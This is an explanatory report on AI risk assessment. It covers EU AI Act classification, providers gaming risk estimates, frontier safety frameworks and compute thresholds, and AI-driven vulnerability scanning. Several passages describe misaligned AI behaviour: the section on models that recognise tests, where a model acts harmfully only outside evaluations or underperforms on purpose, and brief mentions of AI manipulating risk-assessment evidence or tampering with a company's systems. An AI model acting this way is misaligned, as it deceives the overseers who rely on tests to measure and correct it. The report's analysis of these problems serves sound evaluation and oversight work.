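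Newer models answer questions about the Act well. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 110 questions written or checked by experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with access to excerpts from the law, got about 89% completely right. Only two of the five assistants other developers built for such work did better overall than the standard models.

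Two of the questions the systems failed most often were about the exceptions for minor tasks. One asked whether AI that detects patterns in past decisions is high-risk when it serves a use on the Annex III list. The answer key required a clear no, and nearly all the systems lost the point with answers such as "not necessarily". But the systems were arguably right, since such software stays high-risk if it profiles people. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this result may partly reflect the preference of the person who wrote the key. Answering questions about the law is also easier than classifying a product, because the question already contains the relevant facts.

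A tool called TERE4AI classifies AI systems in two separate steps. A language model extracts facts from a system's documentation, with a quotation for each fact, and fixed rules then turn the facts into a risk level. A person can correct the facts before the tool applies the rules. This makes mistakes easier to trace than when a model assigns the level directly.

Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues tested TERE4AI on two open-source systems in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (November 2026). The first was a tool that ranks job applicants' résumés, much like the hiring tool. TERE4AI classified it as high-risk, and all five AI ethics experts who reviewed the result agreed. The second was a program that outlines organs in medical scans and also predicts characteristics of the patient's body. TERE4AI classified it as high-risk too, under the rule on biometric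 categorisation. Three of the experts agreed, one thought it was prohibited, and one could not tell.

The researchers chose the second system because its classification was debatable, so the disagreement is not surprising. Two systems are far too few to estimate how often TERE4AI is right, and the study was mainly about the detailed requirements it writes after setting the risk level. The experts were not lawyers and saw TERE4AI's output before answering, so even their agreement on the résumé tool is limited evidence of correctness. Schnitzer and colleagues note that their own four raters, who sorted the Act's requirements, shared a professional background, and that such people can agree with each other without interpreting the law correctly. For the résumé tool, though, the text of Annex III supports the experts.

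### The argument about risk hacking

Providers can also misclassify a system on purpose. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act encourages this "risk hacking" because higher risk levels bring more duties, and providers do much of the assessment themselves using a vague definition of risk.

The financial incentive is substantial, at least for small companies. The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply. The median start-up in its sample had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on the risk level, so compliance could cost about 9% to 22% of the total such a company had raised.

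A provider can lower an estimated risk by collecting little data, as well as by choosing a convenient definition of the harmful event. If the provider estimates probability only from observed frequency, a harm that has not yet occurred will have an estimated probability of zero, and so an estimated risk of zero, however severe it would be.

Suppose the hiring tool wrongly buries one application in 1,000, and the software company tests it on 200 applications. The chance that the test contains no such mistakes is 0.999^200, or about 82%. In that case, the company could report an error probability of zero. A more cautious assessor would report the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the test result. At a 95% confidence level, that rate is about 1.5%, or up to 75 mistakes a year at the furniture retailer, which receives 5,000 applications a year.

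If zero observed mistakes counts as zero risk, the company benefits from testing as little as possible, whereas under the cautious method it has to test more to lower the estimate. A test of 3,000 applications with no mistakes would reduce the upper limit to 0.1%, but a tool that buries one application in 1,000 would pass such a test only about 5% of the time.

Gasiola and colleagues favour methods that would limit these choices, such as making several estimates of probability and ranking harms by severity. Judging severity first would also prevent a provider from dismissing a grave harm just because nobody has observed it yet. Gasiola and colleagues warn against letting providers and deployers choose the method.

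Taking that choice away from companies matters most, because the other safeguards only work if someone enforces them. When there are several estimates, a regulator still has to decide which one counts if one is above the limit for high risk and another is below it. A provider that ranks the severity of harms itself can also rank them too low.

Risk hacking is still a prediction, and nobody has shown how common it is. The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so companies have had little reason to try it. Something similar may have happened in New York, where nearly all the employers that replied to researchers said the city's hiring law did not apply to them, although they may have been right.

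The Commission's draft approach to Article 6(3) doesn't rely on a probability that providers could manipulate. If the Commission keeps this approach, providers will be more likely to manipulate their descriptions of systems, for instance by calling a ranking "preparatory". Authorities can check a description against the product more easily than they can check a probability, but this only helps if they do check. Probability would still matter after classification, when the provider of a high-risk system has to show that the residual risk is acceptable.

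### Harms that correct sorting still misses

Even if every provider classified its systems honestly and correctly, some harmful systems would still be put at a low risk level, most obviously those whose use is not on the list. While drafting the law, the Commission considered having each provider assess its own system against general criteria, which might have caught dangerous uses that the list leaves out. It rejected the idea because companies would have faced more uncertainty and higher costs.

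Lawmakers can add a missing use to a list only after someone notices the omission. In 2021, the Commission left election campaigns off its proposed list because it expected another law to cover them. The final Act lists AI meant to influence how people vote.

Small harms that affect many people are especially easy to leave out of a list of high-risk uses. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where a single post may affect a user's mental health only slightly. If one post in 10,000 upsets somebody and a platform shows a billion posts a day, 100,000 people could be upset every day. Each case looks too minor to list, and the total harm is hard to see from any one case. Other laws may cover the platform, but nobody would learn of the harm from its risk level under the AI Act.

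Sharp boundaries can also give the providers of nearly identical products very different duties. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of software that plans employees' shifts, which may be low-risk if it uses only neutral information, such as the expected number of customers, but could easily become high-risk if it uses characteristics of the employees. A provider that removes these characteristics to avoid the high-risk level also removes a likely source of discrimination. But the low-risk version could still give the worst shifts to the same people every week, and the Act would not require its provider to check for this.

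The third gap appears after classification, when customers find new uses for a product. The furniture retailer would do this if it used a general office assistant to rank job applicants. Under the rule, the provider's duties would then pass to the retailer, but this works only if someone there realises that the risk level has changed. Many start-ups in the 2026 study sold products for use across several industries. Even the AI systems that Virgolin and colleagues tested often failed a question about a use outside the intended one.

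A system can also become more harmful while its use stays the same. When the bias of Amsterdam's welfare model changed direction, a classification by purpose would not have changed. The appliedAI Institute for Europe recommends that start-ups repeat the classification as their products change, which would help with new uses but would not have revealed the new bias in Amsterdam's model.

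## Testing general-purpose models and assigning them to levels

Amsterdam's welfare model had one task, so the city knew which mistakes to count. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for its maker to list in advance. The software company could build its hiring tool on such a model while other customers use the same model to write code, summarise medical notes or plan chemistry lessons.

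Neither use assessment nor classification by purpose suits a general-purpose model well. Each use assessment covers a particular setting, and a general-purpose model can be used in many. If a model had 10,000 uses and each took 100 hours to assess, the developer would need a million hours, or more than 500 people working for a year. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose. The hiring tool is high-risk under European law whichever model it runs on, but that classification doesn't show whether the model could also help someone make a weapon.

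Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, therefore start from the worst harms they can foresee. They test whether a model has the abilities those harms would require, and if it does, they apply stricter safeguards.

### From a risk model to a release decision

The process has five steps. The developer writes a risk model describing who might use the AI to cause a harm, what that person lacks, and how the AI might supply it. A capability evaluation then tests whether the AI can supply it. The results are compared with a threshold, set beforehand, for requiring stricter protection. The developer chooses safeguards to match, and finally decides whether to release the model to everyone, some customers or nobody.

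*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contains a typical example. It sets a threshold for AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. For such systems, the company plans to maintain filters on dangerous exchanges, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls. It calls these protections the AI Safety Level 3 standard. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under that standard after testing it.

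Ideally, the developer measures the safeguards as well as the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an if-then rule. For example, a developer might decide that if a model raises beginners' success at a test task by ten percentage points, its filters must stop 99% of the misuse attempts in another test. If the filters stop only 90%, the developer should pause until they improve.

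A safeguard also has to be switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover its contractors' chats for 11 months. The company disclosed this itself in August 2026 and lowered its February verdict. Most of those chats were presumably harmless, but testing the filters could not have revealed the gap.

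### What a capability evaluation measures

One way to measure how much dangerous help a model gives is to compare people who have access to it with people who don't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials in which beginners simulate a central part of an attack with or without a model. The trials measure how much the model raises the beginners' success rate.

Suppose 40 people attempt the task without the model and eight succeed, while 14 of another 40 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 20% to 35%, but as in the retailer's test of 200 applications, chance could explain the gap. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in six. A developer could therefore report either a 75% increase in the success rate or no reliable evidence of improvement. A trial ten times as large would resolve this, but recruiting 800 people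 takes time, and by then the developer may have a newer model to test. When the possible harm is grave, treating the small trial as a warning seems wiser than waiting for proof.

Many evaluations give tasks directly to the model, and the results then depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer needs only one success, so a model with a low success rate per attempt can still be useful to them.

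A success shows that the model has an ability, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given poor instructions or left out a useful tool. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how much more the model could do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

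### Probabilistic risk assessment

Capability evaluations do not measure how likely harm is. Engineers in other industries estimate this with probabilistic risk assessment. For a nuclear plant, they trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate how likely each one is.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the method for AI. Assessors identify the hazards that could come from each of a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the things it has access to, then trace the steps from each hazard to a harm in society. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as "between 1% and 10%", instead of single numbers, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

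Suppose an assessor wants to know how often criminals will use a general-purpose model to steal applicants' files from employers who use the hiring tool:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 100 |
| Share that get past the model's safeguards | 1% | 10% |
| Share of those that succeed because of the model | 1% | 10% |
| Expected thefts per year | 0.001 | 1 |

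The estimate ranges from one theft in a thousand years to one a year, because multiplying three tenfold bands gives a thousandfold range. That is too wide to settle whether the risk is acceptable. The calculation can still be useful, because it shows that safeguards ten times as effective would make both ends of the range ten times lower, and because critics can point to the figure they think is wrong.

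Risk is harder to quantify for AI than for a power station. Engineers can often calculate a station's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. The model's behaviour also changes with new training, and attackers adapt to its safeguards.

Wisakanto and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the AI field had failed to adopt quantified assessments suited to the potential harm. Companies' published documents suggest that full probabilistic assessment is still rare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles one in that it divides the risk of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend, into separate claims about the models and the safeguards. But the claims use words such as "unlikely" and "low", which can show that a risk has risen but not by how much. For example, according to SC Media's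 *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the same report raised its risk rating for hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents.

### Thresholds for computing power

Computing power is the easiest threshold to apply, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation for language models is:

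Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

This model would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", which gives its provider extra duties. This classification is separate from the Act's risk levels for systems. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

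California's 2025 law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to the National Law Review, the strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law also uses 10^26 operations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier AI.

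California's threshold already looks too high to capture many of the strongest models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, gives data on how Anthropic trains its models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), so it is comparable with the law's.

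SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the law's definition of a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so one such model is enough for the law to cover the company. A commenter on the forum post thinks the most powerful Claude models may well be above the threshold. But some duties, such as publishing a report before release, apply to individual models, and a model below the threshold would not trigger them however capable it was.

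A fixed computing threshold goes out of date because training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed to reach the same ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in one year could then be matched with 4 × 10^25 the next year, which is below the Californian threshold. After three years, 4.4 × 10^24 would be enough, which is below the European threshold too. The California Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year, which could help, but lowering the threshold would also cover older and less efficient models that pose little danger.

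OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. This would account for more efficient pretraining, but not for reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. These comparisons are a reason to base thresholds on what the finished model can do.

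### Capability thresholds at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links capabilities to safeguards. The companies revise these frameworks often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 version with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

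| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misaligned AI |
| Thresholds | A described ability in each area | "High" and "Critical" in each area | One or more "critical capability levels" in each area |
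| Consequence | The company's planned safeguards, plus stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and already during development at Critical | Security measures and a review of the safety argument before release |

The companies also differ on how severe a harm must be to count. OpenAI's framework concerns harms such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic gives no number. The harm from a biased hiring tool is far too small to meet any of these definitions. A general-purpose model could remain below every threshold and still rank qualified women too low, so the retailer's own assessment remains just as necessary.

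The companies set different thresholds even for the same ability. One of Anthropic's two conditions for automated research is that AI progress doubles in speed, to two years' progress in one, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, the combined gain is ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. A company could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's.

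Anthropic may be close to its own threshold. An outside assessment in November 2026 found that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This does not prove that the company has crossed the threshold, because the past year may be the wrong baseline and AI may not be the main cause. Outsiders also have little chance of checking whether it has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

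The other condition is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. On the company's test of this ability, an unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The test may leave out the hardest parts of the researchers' work, so the score doesn't show what share of that work Model 2 can do.

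### What the companies promise to do

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how a new version substantially changed the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the policy, Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

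Anthropic reasons that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused and the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. That could well happen, but every company can make the same argument, and then none of them has to pause first. Anthropic's answer is to make commitments that apply when it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same.

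Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, before this change. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on each criterion:

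| Area | Median score | With the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because they tested for a fixed list of dangers. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Safeguards against losing control of an AI system were often only research plans. Independent oversight was weak, with seven of the twelve companies scoring zero on internal audit.

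The percentages depend on a demanding ideal that study co-author Siméon Campos had helped to develop. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The comparison with the best existing practices is more persuasive than the low totals because it requires only what at least one AI company has already promised. It shows that a company could score three times the median by copying its competitors' best practices.

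Vague promises matter more now that laws refer to these frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise that a company "may consider" pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a measured threshold. The law could therefore discourage precise commitments unless the state also sets minimum requirements. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. In November 2026, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

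### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, it gave about 50 partners access so they could find and repair flaws in their own products. Many of these partners maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, explains the reasoning.

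The concern was that attackers could use such a model to exploit flawed software far more cheaply and easily than before. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the model's abilities, supported this concern when it reported that the model was the first to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe harm from misuse. It also expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to get a head start.

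The decision followed the usual steps, except that Anthropic's July policy sets no capability threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind have such thresholds. The best-known case of a company restricting a model for safety reasons thus seems to have depended more on judgment than on a rule written in advance. That reflects well on the company's judgment, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision from a list of thresholds, and they can't be sure the company would decide the same way under more commercial pressure.

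How much the restriction helped depends on how many of the flaws defenders repaired before anyone else had a comparable model. The restriction also left a private company to choose who got protection first. Anthropic planned to add partners together with the American and allied governments, and to make models of this class generally available once it had much stronger safeguards.

Later models came with such safeguards. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 with measures against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also added limits on requests for help building frontier language models, and users cannot see when these limits apply. Under a separate programme that Anthropic had announced by May, verified security professionals can use its models for legitimate work without some of the cybersecurity safeguards.

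Holding back a model still leaves some risks, because the developer can use it internally. SC Media reports that Anthropic's researchers used the unreleased Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering. A model with that much access could damage the company's systems or influence the training of its successors, so Anthropic's risk report also covers internal use.

### AI systems as testers and graders

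Developers now use AI to run part of these tests. Often, one model generates questions for the model being tested, varying the topics and phrasing, and a third model grades the answers against written criteria. People choose which risks to test for, write the criteria and check some of the grades. Developers can examine many thousands of conversations this way, far more than a human team could read.

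AI testers can also perform well compared with human testers. Anthropic built an automated system to look for ways around its biological weapons filters, and compared it with the hundreds of people in its reward programme. In October 2026, the company announced that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding their combined results (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, so an independent repetition would be more convincing.

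A weakness of this method is that the grader makes mistakes, and the dangerous answers it misses are harder to catch than the harmless ones it flags. Suppose the model gave dangerous help in ten of 1,000 conversations, and the grader finds nine of them but also flags 20 harmless ones. People can easily read the 29 flagged conversations and discard the false positives. But if they read a random 100 of the other 971, they have only about a 10% chance of finding the dangerous one the grader missed. A grader from the same developer as the tested model may also have learned the same blind spots, and would therefore miss the same kind of answer every time.

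Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Such a review may find errors that people missed, but it is hardly independent, because the assessment is about whether Claude models are trustworthy. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its policy. It expects that AI may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that assessors will then have to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

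### When a model recognises the test

All these evaluations depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use, which is becoming less safe to assume. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document that accompanied the model in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and the company's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

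Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of ordinary tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 0.2% without bringing the estimate closer to 2%. Tests can also underestimate a model's dangerous abilities if the model performs below its best when it recognises a test.

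Signs that a model is aware of being tested do not prove that this awareness changes its behavior, and a model may also mistake real work for a test. Developers can compare test results with records of actual use, which would reveal a difference as large as the one in this example. This comparison is much less useful for the catastrophic harms that the thresholds are meant to prevent, because developers cannot wait for enough of them to happen to calculate a rate.

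## Using AI to find flaws in software

Security teams also use AI to assess other software. They give a language model a program's source code and have it look for vulnerabilities. Since 2024, this has gone from a research demonstration to scans that produce suspected flaws faster than people can check them.

### From reading code to a patch

Using AI to find and fix a software flaw involves five stages. A model reads the code and identifies a possible flaw. The model or a person then tries to reproduce the flaw by running the program and triggering it. Security staff triage the results, discarding false findings and ranking the rest. They report the real flaws privately to the program's maintainers, the people responsible for its code. The maintainers then write a patch to fix the flaws.

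Suppose the software company scans its hiring tool, and the model flags a possible flaw that would let one applicant open another's file. The flaw is unconfirmed until a tester creates two fictional applicants in a test copy of the tool, logs in as one and opens the other's file. If the tester can't open the file, perhaps because another part of the program checks every request first, the finding is a false positive.

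Reports are private because a published flaw helps attackers until users have installed the patch. According to Anthropic, the convention is that the finder waits 90 days before publishing the details, or until about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner. Under its own policy, Anthropic generally has a human researcher confirm each flaw before reporting it. It also tells maintainers that AI found the flaw and includes a proposed patch if it has one.

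### Fuzzing, static analysis and human review

Before language models, programmers had three main ways to look for flaws. The slowest was to have an expert read the code. Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic, has 4.9 million lines, so one reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need more than 13 years.

Static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running the program, is much faster. It can cover millions of lines but raises many false alarms, because code that looks dangerous on its own may be harmless in context.

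Fuzzing means running a program on enormous amounts of random input to see whether it crashes. A crash is good evidence of a fault, so false positives are less of a problem. The difficulty is reaching the fault. Suppose a flaw matters only if the input contains one particular four-byte code. A random guess has a 1 in 256^4 chance of being right, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. At 10,000 attempts a second, guessing the code would take about five days on average, and guessing an eight-byte code would take about 58 million years.

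Modern fuzzers improve on purely random testing by keeping and varying any input that reaches a new part of the program. This doesn't help much when the fuzzer already reaches the flawed part but never produces the exact condition that triggers the flaw. VentureBeat (2026) reports an example from Anthropic in which fuzzers ran the code containing a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg five million times without triggering it.

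A language model reads code more like a human reviewer does, but much faster. It can compare what the code does with what it seems meant to do, and work out what kind of input the program expects. It can also find flaws that don't cause a crash. In October 2026, Ticong reported in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that some of the 493 issues, found in 25 projects, were protections that had silently stopped working. A program may run normally without such a protection, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss the problem.

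### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether software could find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. The systems searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37%. DARPA first announced a total of 70 planted flaws, which would have made the final result 77%, but later corrected it.

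The systems used both language models and older methods. To separate the two, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs under laboratory conditions:

| Language of the program | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing alone | Found only by the teams' systems | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

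Plain fuzzing could therefore have found more than half of the flaws. The AI systems helped most with Java programs, which often accept only input with a complex structure that random changes would break. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models with finding most of the 22 extra flaws, since few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had information on which lines of code had recently changed, so models seem to be especially useful when they have a hint about where to look.

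The teams' systems were less impressive at judging other tools' alerts. The organisers sent the teams 13 static analysis alerts, eight of them real. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgement classified ten and nine correctly, while calling every alert real would have got eight right. Thirteen alerts are too few to show much, but the results give little reason to leave triage to a model.

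Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, try to repair the planted flaws. Experts rejected 20 of the 53 patches that had passed every automatic check. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

The teams' systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. Planted flaws might be artificially easy to find, so the unplanted ones are better evidence that the systems would be useful outside a competition.

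### Google's Big Sleep

Big Sleep is an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Google's security research team, Project Zero. In October 2024, it found a serious vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program. The maintainers fixed it the same day, before the flawed code had reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

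The researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked whether similar problems remained elsewhere, rather than asking it to search all of the code for anything suspicious. They then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but did not find it in 150 hours of processor time. Even so, they thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. The existing fuzzers had missed the flaw partly because their set-ups left out the relevant component or used an older version of it.

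In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had helped find another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were about to use. Google Cloud says the company identified it by combining Big Sleep with intelligence about attackers, so it is hard to tell how much the agent contributed. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* gives the same account, which comes from Google.

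### Project Glasswing's figures for May 2026

Anthropic's Project Glasswing operates on a much larger scale. Besides giving partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from the public, the company used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic published these results on 22 May 2026:

| Open-source scan | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
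| Of these, rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of the 6,202, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of the 1,752, real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Of the 1,752, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did a little. Of the 1,752 reported flaws they checked, 165 were false positives and another 493 were real but less severe than the model had estimated. The model was therefore much better at recognising a flaw than at judging how serious it was.

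From these figures, Anthropic estimated that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws:

6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

Only 1,094 of those were confirmed. The other 2,779 are a projection that assumes people would confirm the same share of the 4,450 unchecked flaws as of the 1,752 they checked. If the 1,752 were a random sample, chance could put the estimate off by only about 120 in either direction. But Anthropic did not explain in the update how it chose them. If checkers began with the most convincing cases, the rest would contain fewer serious flaws than projected. If people confirmed the unchecked flaws at half the rate, the total would be about 2,480.

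The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the 16,817 flaws that the model rated medium or low. Some of those may be serious, and the published figures do not show how often the model underrated a flaw.

### The count in November

By 2 November 2026, the number of suspected flaws had risen to 37,966, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for its open-source work. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This rate covers flaws of every severity, so it is not directly comparable with the 90.6% from May, which covered only flaws the model rated high or critical.

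The number of reports sent to maintainers also grew, from 1,596 across 281 projects on 22 May to 5,087 across 680 projects by November, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By then, maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, often because maintainers wanted them sooner, and it warns that these may include false positives.

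Anthropic made such reports easier to get in October. Its *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a free service for projects that choose to receive the model's findings without human review. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic also merged Glasswing and its programme for verified security professionals into three levels of access that month.

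VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions how the 94.2% rate could have risen while Anthropic marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and withdrew 419. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as repeats of its own findings. A repeated finding is still a real flaw, so the duplicates don't make the 94.2% wrong, but they do mean there are fewer separate flaws than findings.

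A better objection is that the rate covers only a sixth of the findings. The 6,376 checked cases are some evidence about similar unchecked ones, but the unchecked ones probably differ because Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious. Cornelißen (2026), who also runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws, goes slightly too far in concluding in *Glasswing* that the rate is no evidence about the rest.

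Results were much worse for unreviewed reports to curl, a program for transferring data. VulnCheck states that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and not yet assessed nine. Cornelißen could not verify these figures because they came from an inaccessible LinkedIn post. A single project can't establish a general rate, and the two measures differ. Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if the maintainers consider it outside what the program is supposed to withstand, whereas curl could reject the same bug as not being a vulnerability.

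### Partners, Mozilla and a rival company

In May, Anthropic also reported that Glasswing's partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. This total is separate from the estimate of nearly 3,900 for open-source projects, and it is harder to assess because Anthropic published no figures on how many of the partners' findings anyone had checked.

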